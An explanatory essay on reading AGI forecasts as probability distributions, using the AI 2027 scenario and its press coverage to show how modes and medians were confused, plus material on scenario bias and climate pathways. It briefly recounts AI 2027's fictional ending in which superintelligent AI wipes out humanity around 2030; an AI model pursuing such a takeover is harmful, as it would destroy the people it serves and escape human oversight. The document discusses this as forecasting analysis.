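# Communicating AGI forecasts as probability distributions instead of single dates

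## What a forecast of AGI's arrival contains

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people at nearly all cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for whether a system qualifies, and forecasters use different thresholds.

Researchers, company heads and hobbyist forecasters have all published views on when AGI will arrive. The careful ones assign some probability to next year, some to each year after that, and the remainder to the distant future and to "never". This spread of probabilities is an arrival distribution. The public often hears only a single year. Someone who plans only for that year will be unprepared if AGI arrives much earlier or much later, though the forecaster may think either is quite possible.

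### A probability for something that happens once

People can easily picture a 16% chance of rain as a share of days. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, if at all, so there is no share of occasions to count. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, if a probability were only a measure of how often an outcome occurred, a coin tossed exactly once would have a chance of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias.

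The usual solution is to treat the probability as a degree of belief and define it by a bet. Someone whose degree of belief in an event is 16% would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 16 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. The bet is best kept hypothetical, because the event can affect the value of the winnings. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended, when he could not have spent it. Bets on AGI may have a milder version of this problem if its arrival changes what money is worth.

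A degree of belief is a judgement that no instrument can check. The statistician David Spiegelhalter illustrates this with the weather in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*. Anyone can compare a temperature forecast with the temperature measured the next day, but a 70% chance of rain can't be checked this way, because it will either rain or stay dry. An observer can, however, check all the occasions on which the forecaster said 70%. If it rained on about 70% of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level, meaning that the stated probability matches how often the event happens over many forecasts.

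Some forecasters are well calibrated. In *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, Murphy and Winkler (1974) had two experienced forecasters at the National Weather Service office in Denver give temperature ranges that they thought were 50% and 75% likely to contain the day's high or low. The actual temperatures fell inside the ranges almost exactly that often. The ranges were also much narrower than ones drawn from past climate records, which matters because a forecaster who only repeats the long-run average can be well calibrated without telling anyone anything new. Two other forecasters, who assigned probabilities to ranges of fixed width, were considerably overconfident. With two people in each group, the difference may be due to the people as much as the format. On the forecasting website Metaculus, which collects probabilities from thousands of people and scores them once the outcome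 is clear, events that the community put at 80% have happened about 82% of the time, according to a count in the discussion of *Simple Forecasting Metrics?*.

It is doubtful how far this carries over to AGI, because a weather forecaster gets a result every day, while an AGI forecaster gets only one, perhaps decades later. An AGI forecaster can therefore build a record only on other questions, and the recent record on the most closely related ones is poor. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts about AI in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and Todd himself had all expected slower progress than occurred.

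### An invented forecast, read step by step

The forecast below is invented, so its numbers are not evidence about AGI. It is written as if a forecaster had made it at the start of 2025.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that AGI has arrived by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4% | 4% |
| 2026 | 11% | 15% |
| 2027 | 16% | 31% |
| 2028 | 13% | 44% |
| 2029 | 10% | 54% |
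| 2030 | 8% | 62% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 18% | 80% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 12% | 92% |
| Later or never | 8% | |

The mode is the most likely year. Here it is 2027, at only 16%, so the forecaster thinks the odds are about five to one against AGI arriving that year. The row for 2031 to 2035 has a higher probability, but a mode makes sense only among periods of equal length, and that row covers five years, averaging 3.6% each.

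The right-hand column gives the cumulative probability, which is the chance that the event has happened by a given date. For the end of 2027 it is 4 + 11 + 16 = 31%. "In 2027" and "by the end of 2027" sound similar in conversation, but in this forecast the event is nearly twice as likely to happen by the end of 2027 as in 2027 itself.

The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The cumulative probability is 44% at the end of 2028, so reaching the median takes another six percentage points. The forecaster assigns ten points to 2029. If they are spread evenly over the year, the median falls six tenths of the way through it, in August 2029.

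The same method gives any other percentile, the date before which a given share of the probability lies. For the 10th percentile, 2025 has four percentage points and 2026 has eleven, so the total reaches 10% in the middle of 2026. For the 90th, the total is 80% at the end of 2035, and another twelve points are spread evenly over the 15 years from 2036 to 2050. Ten of those points take twelve and a half years to accumulate, so the total reaches 90% in the middle of 2048. The 80% interval is the span between these two dates, 22 years from mid-2026 to mid-2048.

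Murphy and Winkler call an interval of this kind central, because it leaves equal probability on either side. It is not the only range that holds 80%. In the invented forecast the years from 2025 to 2035 hold exactly 80% as well, in half the width. A forecaster who says "80% likely by the end of 2035" and one whose 80% interval runs to 2048 may therefore agree completely. Any one interval, as Murphy and Winkler also note, describes a distribution only in part. (From here on, "80% interval" always means the central one.)

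The invented forecast has no average, though many people would take "about four years" for one. A mean is the sum of each date multiplied by its probability, but "never" has no date, and treating it as infinitely far away makes the sum infinite, however small its probability. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, a short note on the forum LessWrong, offers the conditional mean as a substitute, which counts only the cases in which AGI arrives. Its author guesses that most people who speak of a "two-year timeline" are referring to the median, though some may have no exact measure in mind.

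The conditional mean exists, but a small probability of a very late arrival can change it a lot. Suppose that the last 8% of the invented forecast all stands for "never". The mean of the remaining cases is then March 2031. If half of that 8% instead stands for an arrival at the start of 2100, the conditional mean moves almost three years later, to January 2034, while the median of the same cases moves by only about ten weeks, from March to May 2029. The effect can be much larger in surveys. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) examined the raw answers of AI researchers who in 2023 had given the number of years until a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years because a few respondents had entered enormous numbers.

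### The same numbers as two curves

A forecaster can draw these probabilities in two ways. The yearly curve plots the chance for each year separately. For the invented forecast, it starts at 4% in 2025, peaks at 16% in 2027, and falls to 8% by 2030. The long tail after that is 3.6% a year until 2035 and then 0.8% a year until 2050. The remaining 8% appears on the graph only if someone adds a separate bar for it. Metaculus handles this by leaving the upper end of some date questions open, so that forecasters can put probability beyond the last date shown.

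The cumulative curve shows the probability that AGI has arrived by each date. It rises from zero, most steeply during 2027, crosses 50% in August 2029, and has almost levelled off at 92% by 2050. If the forecast assigns any probability to "never", the curve stays below 100%.

Both curves contain the same information, but they make different features easy to see. On the yearly curve, the mode is the highest point, while the median is unmarked, partway down the slope. On the cumulative curve, the median is easy to find because it is where the line crosses 50%, but the mode is harder to spot because it is where the line is steepest.

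A reader can also use the cumulative curve to find the probability for a given year or the year for a given probability. In the survey of AI researchers, half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. Adamczewski reports that the fixed-year questions systematically produced later forecasts. The two forms should have produced matching answers if each respondent already had a complete curve in mind. Many people, then, form their distribution partly while answering, and a smooth published curve can make their opinions look more settled than they are.

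### Why the long tail points to the future

Nearly every published arrival distribution is lopsided like the invented one, with a steep early side and a long late side. Statisticians call this right skew. The simplest reason for it is that the forecast date can't be in the past. If a forecaster's best guess is four years away, AGI could arrive at most four years earlier than that, but any number of years later.

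People also tend to misjudge durations by multiples. In the discussion of *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post with one forecasting group's estimates, a contributor expected the actual wait to be as likely to be twice a forecaster's guess as half of it. By that reasoning, if the guess is four years, AGI is as likely to arrive two years early as four years late.

Right skew appears even when every year offers the same chance. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which each calendar year is one trial at building AGI, with a probability *p* of success. The chance that AGI has arrived after *n* years is one minus the chance that every trial has failed:

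P(arrival within *n* years) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 10%, the first year has a 10% chance of being the year AGI arrives. The second has a 9% chance, because AGI can arrive then only if it didn't arrive in the first, and the third has an 8.1% chance. The most likely year is the first, and the median is the seventh. Davidson does not claim to know *p*. In the full model, each year without AGI is evidence that *p* is low, which makes the distribution's tail even longer.

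By this arithmetic, the invented forecast gives AGI a 19% chance of arriving in 2027 if it has not come before (16 of the 85 points still left), and the same chance of arriving in 2028 if it has not come by the end of 2027 (13 of 69). The bar for 2028 is lower than the peak in 2027 only because AGI may arrive before 2028, not because the forecaster expects progress to slow between the two years.

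For these reasons the mode usually comes before the median. The order could reverse if a forecaster expected success only at the end of a long project with a fixed finishing date, since the long tail could then be on the early side. Published AGI forecasts rarely look like that. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord discusses the distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo then held for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo is an author of AI 2027, a scenario that many news outlets reported as a prediction for that year. His distribution peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's own distribution, for AI that transforms the world, was wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Kokotajlo's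 forecast has since changed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026), which he co-wrote, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI at about the level in his earlier forecast would arrive before 2028.

Ord suspects that a good part of the public disagreement about AGI comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. The invented forecaster could tell one audience that AGI may well arrive within three years, given the 31% chance of that, and tell another that it will probably take more than four, since 56% of the probability lies after 2028. Both statements are true, but a newspaper could report them as a disagreement. Even carefully chosen words can mislead. Ord thinks nearly everyone who hears "four years" will understand something like three to five, but Kokotajlo's distribution gave a 10% chance that AGI would arrive within one year and a 10%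 chance that it would take more than 25. The press has also confused different measures. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists articles that compare an old most likely year with newer medians.

If a journalist asked the hypothetical forecaster for a date, the forecaster could honestly answer 2027, August 2029, or a 22-year range. This leaves open which answer the forecaster should give and how the listener will interpret it.

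## The most likely year and the median: how AI 2027 was read

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the AI 2027 scenario on 3 April 2025. They set the arrival of very powerful AI in 2027 because most of them thought that year the most likely, or close to it. None of them had 2027 as a median. At the end of December 2025, the group published a new model with later dates. Newspapers reported that the authors had postponed their prediction, with some saying it had moved from 2027 to 2034, but Kokotajlo's own median had moved by about two and a half years.

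*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company whose AI agents improve through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 the agents become good enough at programming to speed up AI research itself. AI passes human level in the middle of that year and becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any person, by early 2028. The story has two endings, one in which AI wipes out humanity around 2030 and one that is more hopeful. By the authors' count, almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

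### Why the authors chose 2027

Kokotajlo began the first draft in January 2024. His median for AGI (the expert-level AI defined in the previous section) was then 2027, according to a record of his forecasts published by the AI Futures Project, which he founded. So the story was originally set in his median year.

The team had a full draft by December 2024. In February 2025 Kokotajlo announced that his median had moved to 2028, mainly because of a model that his co-author Eli Lifland, a forecaster, was developing with Nikola Jurkovic. The model estimated when AI would master a set of research tasks and how long it would then take to close the gaps between those tasks and real work. The team considered moving the story back by about a year. Kokotajlo later said they decided against it because rewriting would have taken a lot of time and would not have changed the story's implications. He said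 they would have made the change if they had concluded from the model that 2027 was implausible.

Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text in a livelier style, gave much the same account at the launch in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely year and that "it would be annoying to change".

Lifland expected AGI later than Kokotajlo did. Two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI company's programming far faster and more cheaply than its engineers. Lifland's own median for that milestone was later, 2030, because he thought the model might be badly built or might leave out causes of delay. He put AGI a year after that, in 2031. The other authors, including Alexander, had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

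The AI 2027 team agreed much more closely about the most likely year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that basically everyone on the team had considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to the most likely. A distribution with a long tail of later years can have a mode in or near 2027 and a median in 2031.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was in 2028, so he gave it less than an even chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than 80% of the futures the team considered possible. That puts it at the 20th percentile of arrival dates, with about a one in five chance that AI arrives so soon. In June 2025 Lifland published a revised model with medians of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder, a milestone that comes before AGI. The model still gave a 25% to 40% chance of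 reaching that milestone by the end of 2027. The team therefore took 2027 seriously, but a reader who took the title AI 2027 as a firm prediction would have been far more confident than any of its authors.

### What a reader could see at the launch

AI 2027's most visible statement about timing was its title. Kokotajlo had argued for a while for "What Superintelligence Looks Like", but discussions with the team convinced him that the title should be short and include the number 27.

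On the front page, Kokotajlo and colleagues called the scenario their "best guess" about what the impact of superhuman AI might look like. The phrase could mean the most likely course of events or the median date, which the authors thought was equally likely to be too early or too late. They attached the first footnote to the sentence containing the phrase, and Kokotajlo has said that they used it to tell readers their medians were somewhat later than 2027.

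The other warnings in the front page's main text are mostly about the course of events. AI 2027 says that it depicts one of many possible futures and that its task is impossible. It compares predicting how superhuman AI in 2027 would go to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, and takes the year as given in both cases. A careful reader could finish the page believing that the authors were fairly sure superhuman AI would arrive in 2027 but unsure how it would go.

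Readers who looked further could find better information. Alexander subtitled the launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" and included Kokotajlo's new median. Kokotajlo told the columnist Ross Douthat in an interview that he was by then guessing 2028. A table in one of the research supplements gave the team's final forecasts, adjusted for what the model might have missed. But the graph the team circulated most widely showed the model's unadjusted output, which put Lifland's dates earlier than he believed. Lifland has said that they had no time to draw a graph of the adjusted forecasts and that circulating this one may have been a mistake.

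Some readers noticed early that people might confuse the scenario's date with the median. One reviewer predicted that this confusion would lead people to look back on the scenario as too fast, and wished that the authors had put a warning somewhere more visible than a footnote. Lifland agreed that a stronger warning would plausibly have been better, but worried that it would have made the authors less credible to readers who are not used to so many caveats.

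On 22 November 2025 the authors added a note to the foreword, in which they say that they do not know exactly when AGI will arrive, that 2027 was their most likely year at publication, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Those two words link to an explanation of right-skewed histograms. The note came before the January newspaper articles, so reporters could have read it, but it does not give the old medians. It uses "somewhat longer" for both Kokotajlo's difference of one year and Lifland's of four.

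### What the newspapers reported

The new model came with a website where visitors could change its assumptions and see the resulting dates. In January 2026 the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post, Inc and the Daily Mirror published articles about the change. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Washington Post's, as the AI Futures Project lists it, was "The world has a few more years". In the trade press, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called Kokotajlo a "leading AI doomsayer" who was rethinking the date of humanity's end.

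The authors replied on 27 January with a list of errors. The first was that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied the authors were confident of a milestone in 2027. Inc's article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), is an extreme case. It opens with the claim that Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI does not reach human level until the middle of that year, and it destroys humanity around 2030, in only one of the two endings. The reporter presented a possible outcome as the forecast and moved it three years earlier, so even a reader who knew the difference between a mode and a median would have been misled.

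The second error was to compare a mode with a median. The authors attribute it to the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* correctly describes 2027 as the "most likely year" for AI to automate coding in the original project. It then treats the whole difference between that year and the new model's dates, the 2030s for automated coding and 2034 for superintelligence, as a revision. But the new dates were medians. The authors' medians were later than their modes from the start, so this comparison would have shown a delay even if they had changed nothing.

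The Independent also quoted a post on X that should have prevented this misreading, in which Kokotajlo wrote that the team's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published" and had since become a bit longer still. The article presents the post as an explanation of the December model, though the AI Futures Project dates the post to November. The article also puts the delay at about three years, but the dates it gives for superintelligence are seven years apart, and it does not explain the difference.

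The third error concerned whose forecast the new dates were. When visitors opened the model's website, it first showed the dates that followed from Lifland's assumptions. A note in the top left corner explained this, but the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all implied that the dates were Kokotajlo's. Inc made the same mistake, although the authors do not list it under this heading: it reported that Kokotajlo now expected superintelligence in 2034. The two men disagreed considerably. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. For coding, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029, according to the AI Futures Project, while the Independent's readers learned that it would take until the 2030s. (The milestone was the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI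 for software engineering.)

The default dates also differed from Lifland's medians because they were calculated differently. The model has many uncertain inputs, such as how quickly AI is improving now. The authors run it many times with inputs drawn at random to get a probability distribution, and the median is the date by which half of the runs have reached the milestone. The dates on the website's opening screen came from a single run with every input set to its own median. The authors warn that the two methods can give significantly different answers.

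An invented example shows why. Suppose that a project has two stages and that each, independently, has a 40% chance of taking one year, a 25% chance of taking two and a 35% chance of taking five. The median for each stage is two years, so a single run with median inputs puts the whole project at four years. The actual probabilities for the total are these:

| Total length | Probability | Chance of finishing by then |
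|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 16% | 16% |
| 3 years | 20% | 36% |
| 4 years | 6.25% | 42.25% |
| 6 years | 28% | 70.25% |
| 7 years | 17.5% | 87.75% |
| 10 years | 12.25% | 100% |

The median is six years. The single run comes out too early because the whole project is late if either of the two stages is long.

Lifland's forecast appears to contain a gap of this kind. He wrote that his median for AGI, January 2035, was a year and a half earlier than the model's, which puts the model's median in mid-2036. Newspapers took an earlier date, 2034, from the opening screen, and that date was for superintelligence, which should come after AGI.

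The authors accepted part of the blame. They called comparing a mode with a median wrong but "tricky", because they had not reported either their old medians or their new most likely years very prominently. A reporter would have needed one or the other to compare two medians or two modes. They also changed the opening screen to Kokotajlo's assumptions. In the comments below the reply, an author wrote that the AI Futures Project had contacted all the publications at their general addresses. One answered, and denied that anything was wrong with its article.

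### How much of the delay was a change of mind

The authors did change their minds, and the published medians show roughly by how much. The table below divides the seven years between 2027 and 2034 into three steps. Like the AI Futures Project, it treats a forecast for a year as the middle of that year.

| Step | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year to his median, both in April 2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2028 | 1 year |
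| Kokotajlo's median in April 2025 to his median in January 2026 | mid-2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's new median for AGI to the newspapers' date for superintelligence | December 2030 | mid-2034 | 3.5 years |

Only the 2.5 years in the middle row, a little over a third of the total, reflect a change of view. The first year was already there at publication. The last 3.5 years come from using Lifland's assumptions, reading a date off a single run, and switching to a later milestone. The published figures are not enough to work out exactly how much each of these contributed.

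The division is approximate. Kokotajlo's median moved by almost three years if his "2028" meant January, and by two if it meant December. The table also uses the shift in his AGI forecast as a proxy for the shift in his superintelligence forecast. These uncertainties could change the middle row by about half a year, but not enough to bring it to seven years.

The Washington Post made a milder version of the mistake when it compared the old most likely year with the median that Kokotajlo had given on X. The gap between them is about three and a half years, the sum of the first two rows, but only about two and a half of those years reflect a change in the forecast.

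The reported delay was still real. Lifland's median also moved by about three and a half years, from 2031 to January 2035, and in his case the whole shift was a change of view. In January 2026 it was true that the AI 2027 team expected AGI later than before, but not that Kokotajlo had moved superintelligence from 2027 to 2034.

Comparing the most likely years would have given yet another answer. The distribution of Kokotajlo's that Toby Ord discussed in March 2026 peaked in 2028, so his most likely year had moved by only one year while his median moved by two and a half. This can happen when a forecaster shifts probability from the next few years into the distant future. In the previous section's invented forecast, moving five percentage points from 2028 and five from 2029 to the period from 2036 to 2050 leaves the most likely year at 2027, with 16%. A newspaper that reported only the most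 likely year would therefore miss the change. But the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 falls from 54% to 44%, and the median moves back 14 months, from August 2029 to the end of September 2030.

The medians soon began to move the other way. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved earlier by a similar amount.

### Whether the most likely year is a fair choice

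Some sympathetic readers thought the choice of 2027 was the real mistake. One asked in an online discussion why a team with medians of 2028 and 2031 had not written about 2029 or 2030, and said using the most likely year felt a bit disingenuous.

Lifland replied that using the mode is fine if the year lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about using it. The percentile condition excludes some modes. In the earlier example of a constant 10% chance each year, the most likely year is the first, which ends at only the 10th percentile, so a story about it would fail. In the invented forecast, the 15th percentile falls at the end of 2026, so a story about 2027 narrowly passes.

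AI 2027 does reasonably well on the first condition. Kokotajlo's median was only a year later than the story, and even by Alexander's more cautious description, the story was near the 20th percentile. It does less well on openness. A footnote, a blog post and a table gave the difference on the day of publication, but readers had to look for it, and the authors later conceded that their old medians had not been prominent.

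Another reason Lifland gave for the choice was that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view. He thought one person with the final say would produce a better story than a committee, and the other authors found 2027 plausible enough to help. He has since said it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between his own view and Kokotajlo's. He also gave some weight to showing the public that things could happen very soon, though he was unsure whether this affected the decision. When someone asked whether the authors had honestly believed the timeline was so short, Kokotajlo answered that he had.

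Much of the disagreement was about consequences. The critic expected that if 2027 passed quietly, many people would conclude that forecasters of this kind are always wrong and ignore the rest of the warning. In the critic's view, a story about 2030 would have stayed relevant longer and still sounded very soon to most people. Someone else answered that it can be prudent to warn the public that a serious danger may come much earlier than they expect, even if the chance of that is below 50%. Others doubted that the year in the title mattered much. They argued that few people will object to the title if AI has visibly changed the world by the end of 2027, and that "AI 2029" would have fared no better if it hasn't.

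The argument for an early warning depends on the public hearing it as a warning about a possibility, and another participant doubted that they would. He thought most people treat a 10% chance of disaster as either impossible or certain, so a vivid story just moves them from the first belief to the second. The January articles are some evidence for this, at least about reporters. But the authors chose those five articles because they contained errors, so the sample cannot show how most readers understood the story.

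A computational physicist who writes as titotal objected instead that the research behind the date was much weaker than it looked. He pointed out that none of the authors had 2027 as their median, and that they defended it as a plausible year with impressive graphs from the timelines model. He then examined the model's code.

One version of the model follows the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. It starts at 15 minutes and doubles after 4.5 months. In the faster of its two main cases, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and so on. An endless series of this kind has a finite sum:

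4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

After 45 months the curve has doubled infinitely many times, so the task length is infinite whatever its starting value. A user of the model tested this by changing the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation draws the doubling time at random and lets AI speed up its own development, and its forecast for a superhuman coder still peaked in mid-2026, with a median of 2035.

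In that test, the most likely year stayed very early even with an absurd assumption about present-day AI, because the peak came from the runs in which the curve shoots up. The long wait in the other runs showed up only in the median. A forecaster who reports the most likely year of such a model is therefore mostly reporting what happens if its fastest assumption is true. AI 2027 gave that assumption a probability of only about 40% to 45%.

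Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted several of titotal's corrections, paid him a $500 bounty and agreed that one of their published graphs did not represent the model's typical behaviour. They disagreed that the date was unsupported. They considered accelerating growth plausible for reasons outside the data; for example, an AI able to do 100-year tasks should need little extra skill to do 1,000-year ones. They also thought an imperfect model was better than none. Kokotajlo had held 2027 as his median for two years before the team built this model, so the scenario's date did not depend on it. This answers the charge that they reverse-engineered the date from a bad curve, but it also means the date rested largely on Kokotajlo's judgement, and the graphs could make that judgement look more exact than it was.

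The last defence of the mode is that the scenario works like a project plan. Someone who expects a project to take six months may list steps that add up to only four, because the other two months are for delays that will probably occur but that nobody can name in advance. On this view, 2027 was the date if each step went roughly as expected, and the later medians included the delays. The critic replied that a plan without delays describes what happens if everything goes smoothly, so the expected outcome is the later date.

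The two-stage project above supports the critic's point. The most likely length for each stage is one year, so a story in which each stage takes its most likely time ends after two years. The chance of finishing that soon is only 16%, and the most likely total is six years. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe writing their scenario in a similar way, one period after another until they reached an ending, and then scrapping it and starting again. A scenario written this way can end earlier than both the mode and the median of the whole forecast. Kokotajlo's team could partly guard against this by comparing the result with their separate forecasts, and they judged that 2027 was close to the mode.

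The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that, in the first year or so after AI 2027 was published, events moved at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. If that pace held from April 2025 onwards, AI would pass human level between autumn 2027 and summer 2028, rather than in mid-2027 as in the scenario.

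## Scenarios: what a detailed story adds and leaves out

*AI 2027* was easy to misread partly because it presented a forecast as a story. A forecast is an estimate of how likely something is, while a scenario is a detailed account of one way events could go and may come with no probability. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, describes its five scenarios as tools for exploring uncertainty and testing policies.

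A plan can also read like a story about the future, but planners choose its events because they want them to happen. People write worst cases to see whether a policy would survive damaging events. The sentence "AI passes human level in 2030" needs a probability in a forecast, but in a plan it is a target, and in a worst case it is something to prepare for.

### Why detail makes a story less likely

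Suppose a story has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening if the steps before it have happened. The chance of the whole story is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 17%

Each step is more likely than not, so a reader who checks them one at a time may object to none of them. The whole story will still probably not happen, and a sixth step of the same kind would lower its probability to 12%.

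The 17% is the probability of the complete story, not of its ending alone. If the last step is the arrival of AGI, the total probability of AGI could be much higher, because it could also arrive by other routes. A critic who shows that a scenario is improbable has therefore not shown that its conclusion is improbable.

AI 2027 includes some details that its own authors considered improbable. Eli Lifland told AXRP that the team had forced itself to specify the fictional AI's goals, though he recalled giving those goals only about a 10% or 20% probability. For the story's most important features, the team tried to choose what it thought most likely.

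A scenario that follows the most likely event at every point can leave out surprises even when at least one is likely overall. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. Such a scenario would contain no extraordinary events, because in any given month the most likely outcome is that none occurs. But if the months are independent, the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably contained too few surprises, though he recognised that each one gives critics something to attack.

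### How detail and imagination change people's estimates

Two things cannot be more likely to happen together than either is on its own. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often judge the combination more likely. In their best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and 85% judged "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". The longer description fits her better, but it cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

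Another of their experiments is closer to AI forecasting. In July 1982 they questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion. The invasion made a suspension easier to explain, and the analysts gave the combination more than three times the probability of the suspension alone.

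One objection to the Linda experiment is that people who see both options may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. As the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, this can't explain the analysts' answers, because each group saw only one of the statements. Members of the public who read a long scenario also rarely see its conclusion stated on its own for comparison.

The effect depends on the wording and the setting. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins recounts the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such biases disappear if the questions ask about frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that this wording greatly reduced the error. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group.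 When the questions asked for the number of men out of 100, only 25% did.

In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) jointly tested the disputed claim that frequency wording eliminates the conjunction error, and still found the error with some frequency wordings. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, found it less often when they paid people for correct answers, and much less often when people could discuss the question in groups of three. The error is therefore real, but how often people make it depends on the conditions. A policy team that discusses a scenario may be less prone to it than someone reading alone.

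Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election. Those who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who had imagined Gerald Ford winning, though the exercise gave neither group new information about the election. Carroll's explanation was that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily it comes to mind.

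That explanation implies that a story that is hard to imagine could have the opposite effect. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) found this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*. Students who imagined having an invented disease with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. Many readers may find a superintelligent AI similarly hard to imagine, so a scenario about one could make it seem more likely to some people and absurd to others. None of these experiments used a story as long or as strange as AI 2027, so they cannot show which reaction is more common.

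A scenario's authors may be the people most exposed to the effect, since they spend months imagining one course of events. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* acknowledges that writing a scenario in detail can lead them to overestimate its likelihood. It also notes that a story follows one path and does not show which parts its authors are sure of, and that a sentence such as "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" reads awkwardly. For AI 2027, the group put such information in footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements.

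### What happened to climate scenarios

Climate scientists have argued for decades about whether scenarios should include probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and deliberately did not say which were more likely.

In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Nature, 2001), the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected to climate scenarios without probabilities. He argued that policymakers need to know how likely dangerous warming is, and that if experts do not tell them, they will make up their own probabilities with less knowledge. For instance, someone might treat the share of scenarios that pass a certain temperature as the probability of passing it, but that share depends on which scenarios happened to be included.

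Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated observations, but future emissions depend on social and political choices that cannot be repeated like an experiment. In their view, expert probabilities for those choices would have no sound basis and would hide the uncertainty.

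AGI forecasters treat a probability as a degree of belief, which answers part of this objection but does not make the number well founded. Publishing probabilities for human choices can also change those choices, a problem that weather forecasts don't have. If a government reads that a climate agreement has a 5% chance, it may stop trying to reach one.

A later climate scenario shows what can happen when the probabilities are missing. In 2011 researchers published four pathways for greenhouse gases. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the extra heating it would cause in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. Its developers gave it no probability but used the phrase "business as usual" in describing it. Many scientists, officials and journalists came to treat it as the future to expect if governments took no further action.

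Hausfather and Peters (2020) criticised this use in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*. RCP8.5 leads to about 5°C of warming by the end of the century and assumes that coal use grows about fivefold. They considered warming of about 3°C more likely under the policies of the time. They thought RCP8.5 was useful for studying an unlikely, high-risk future but should not be presented as the likely one.

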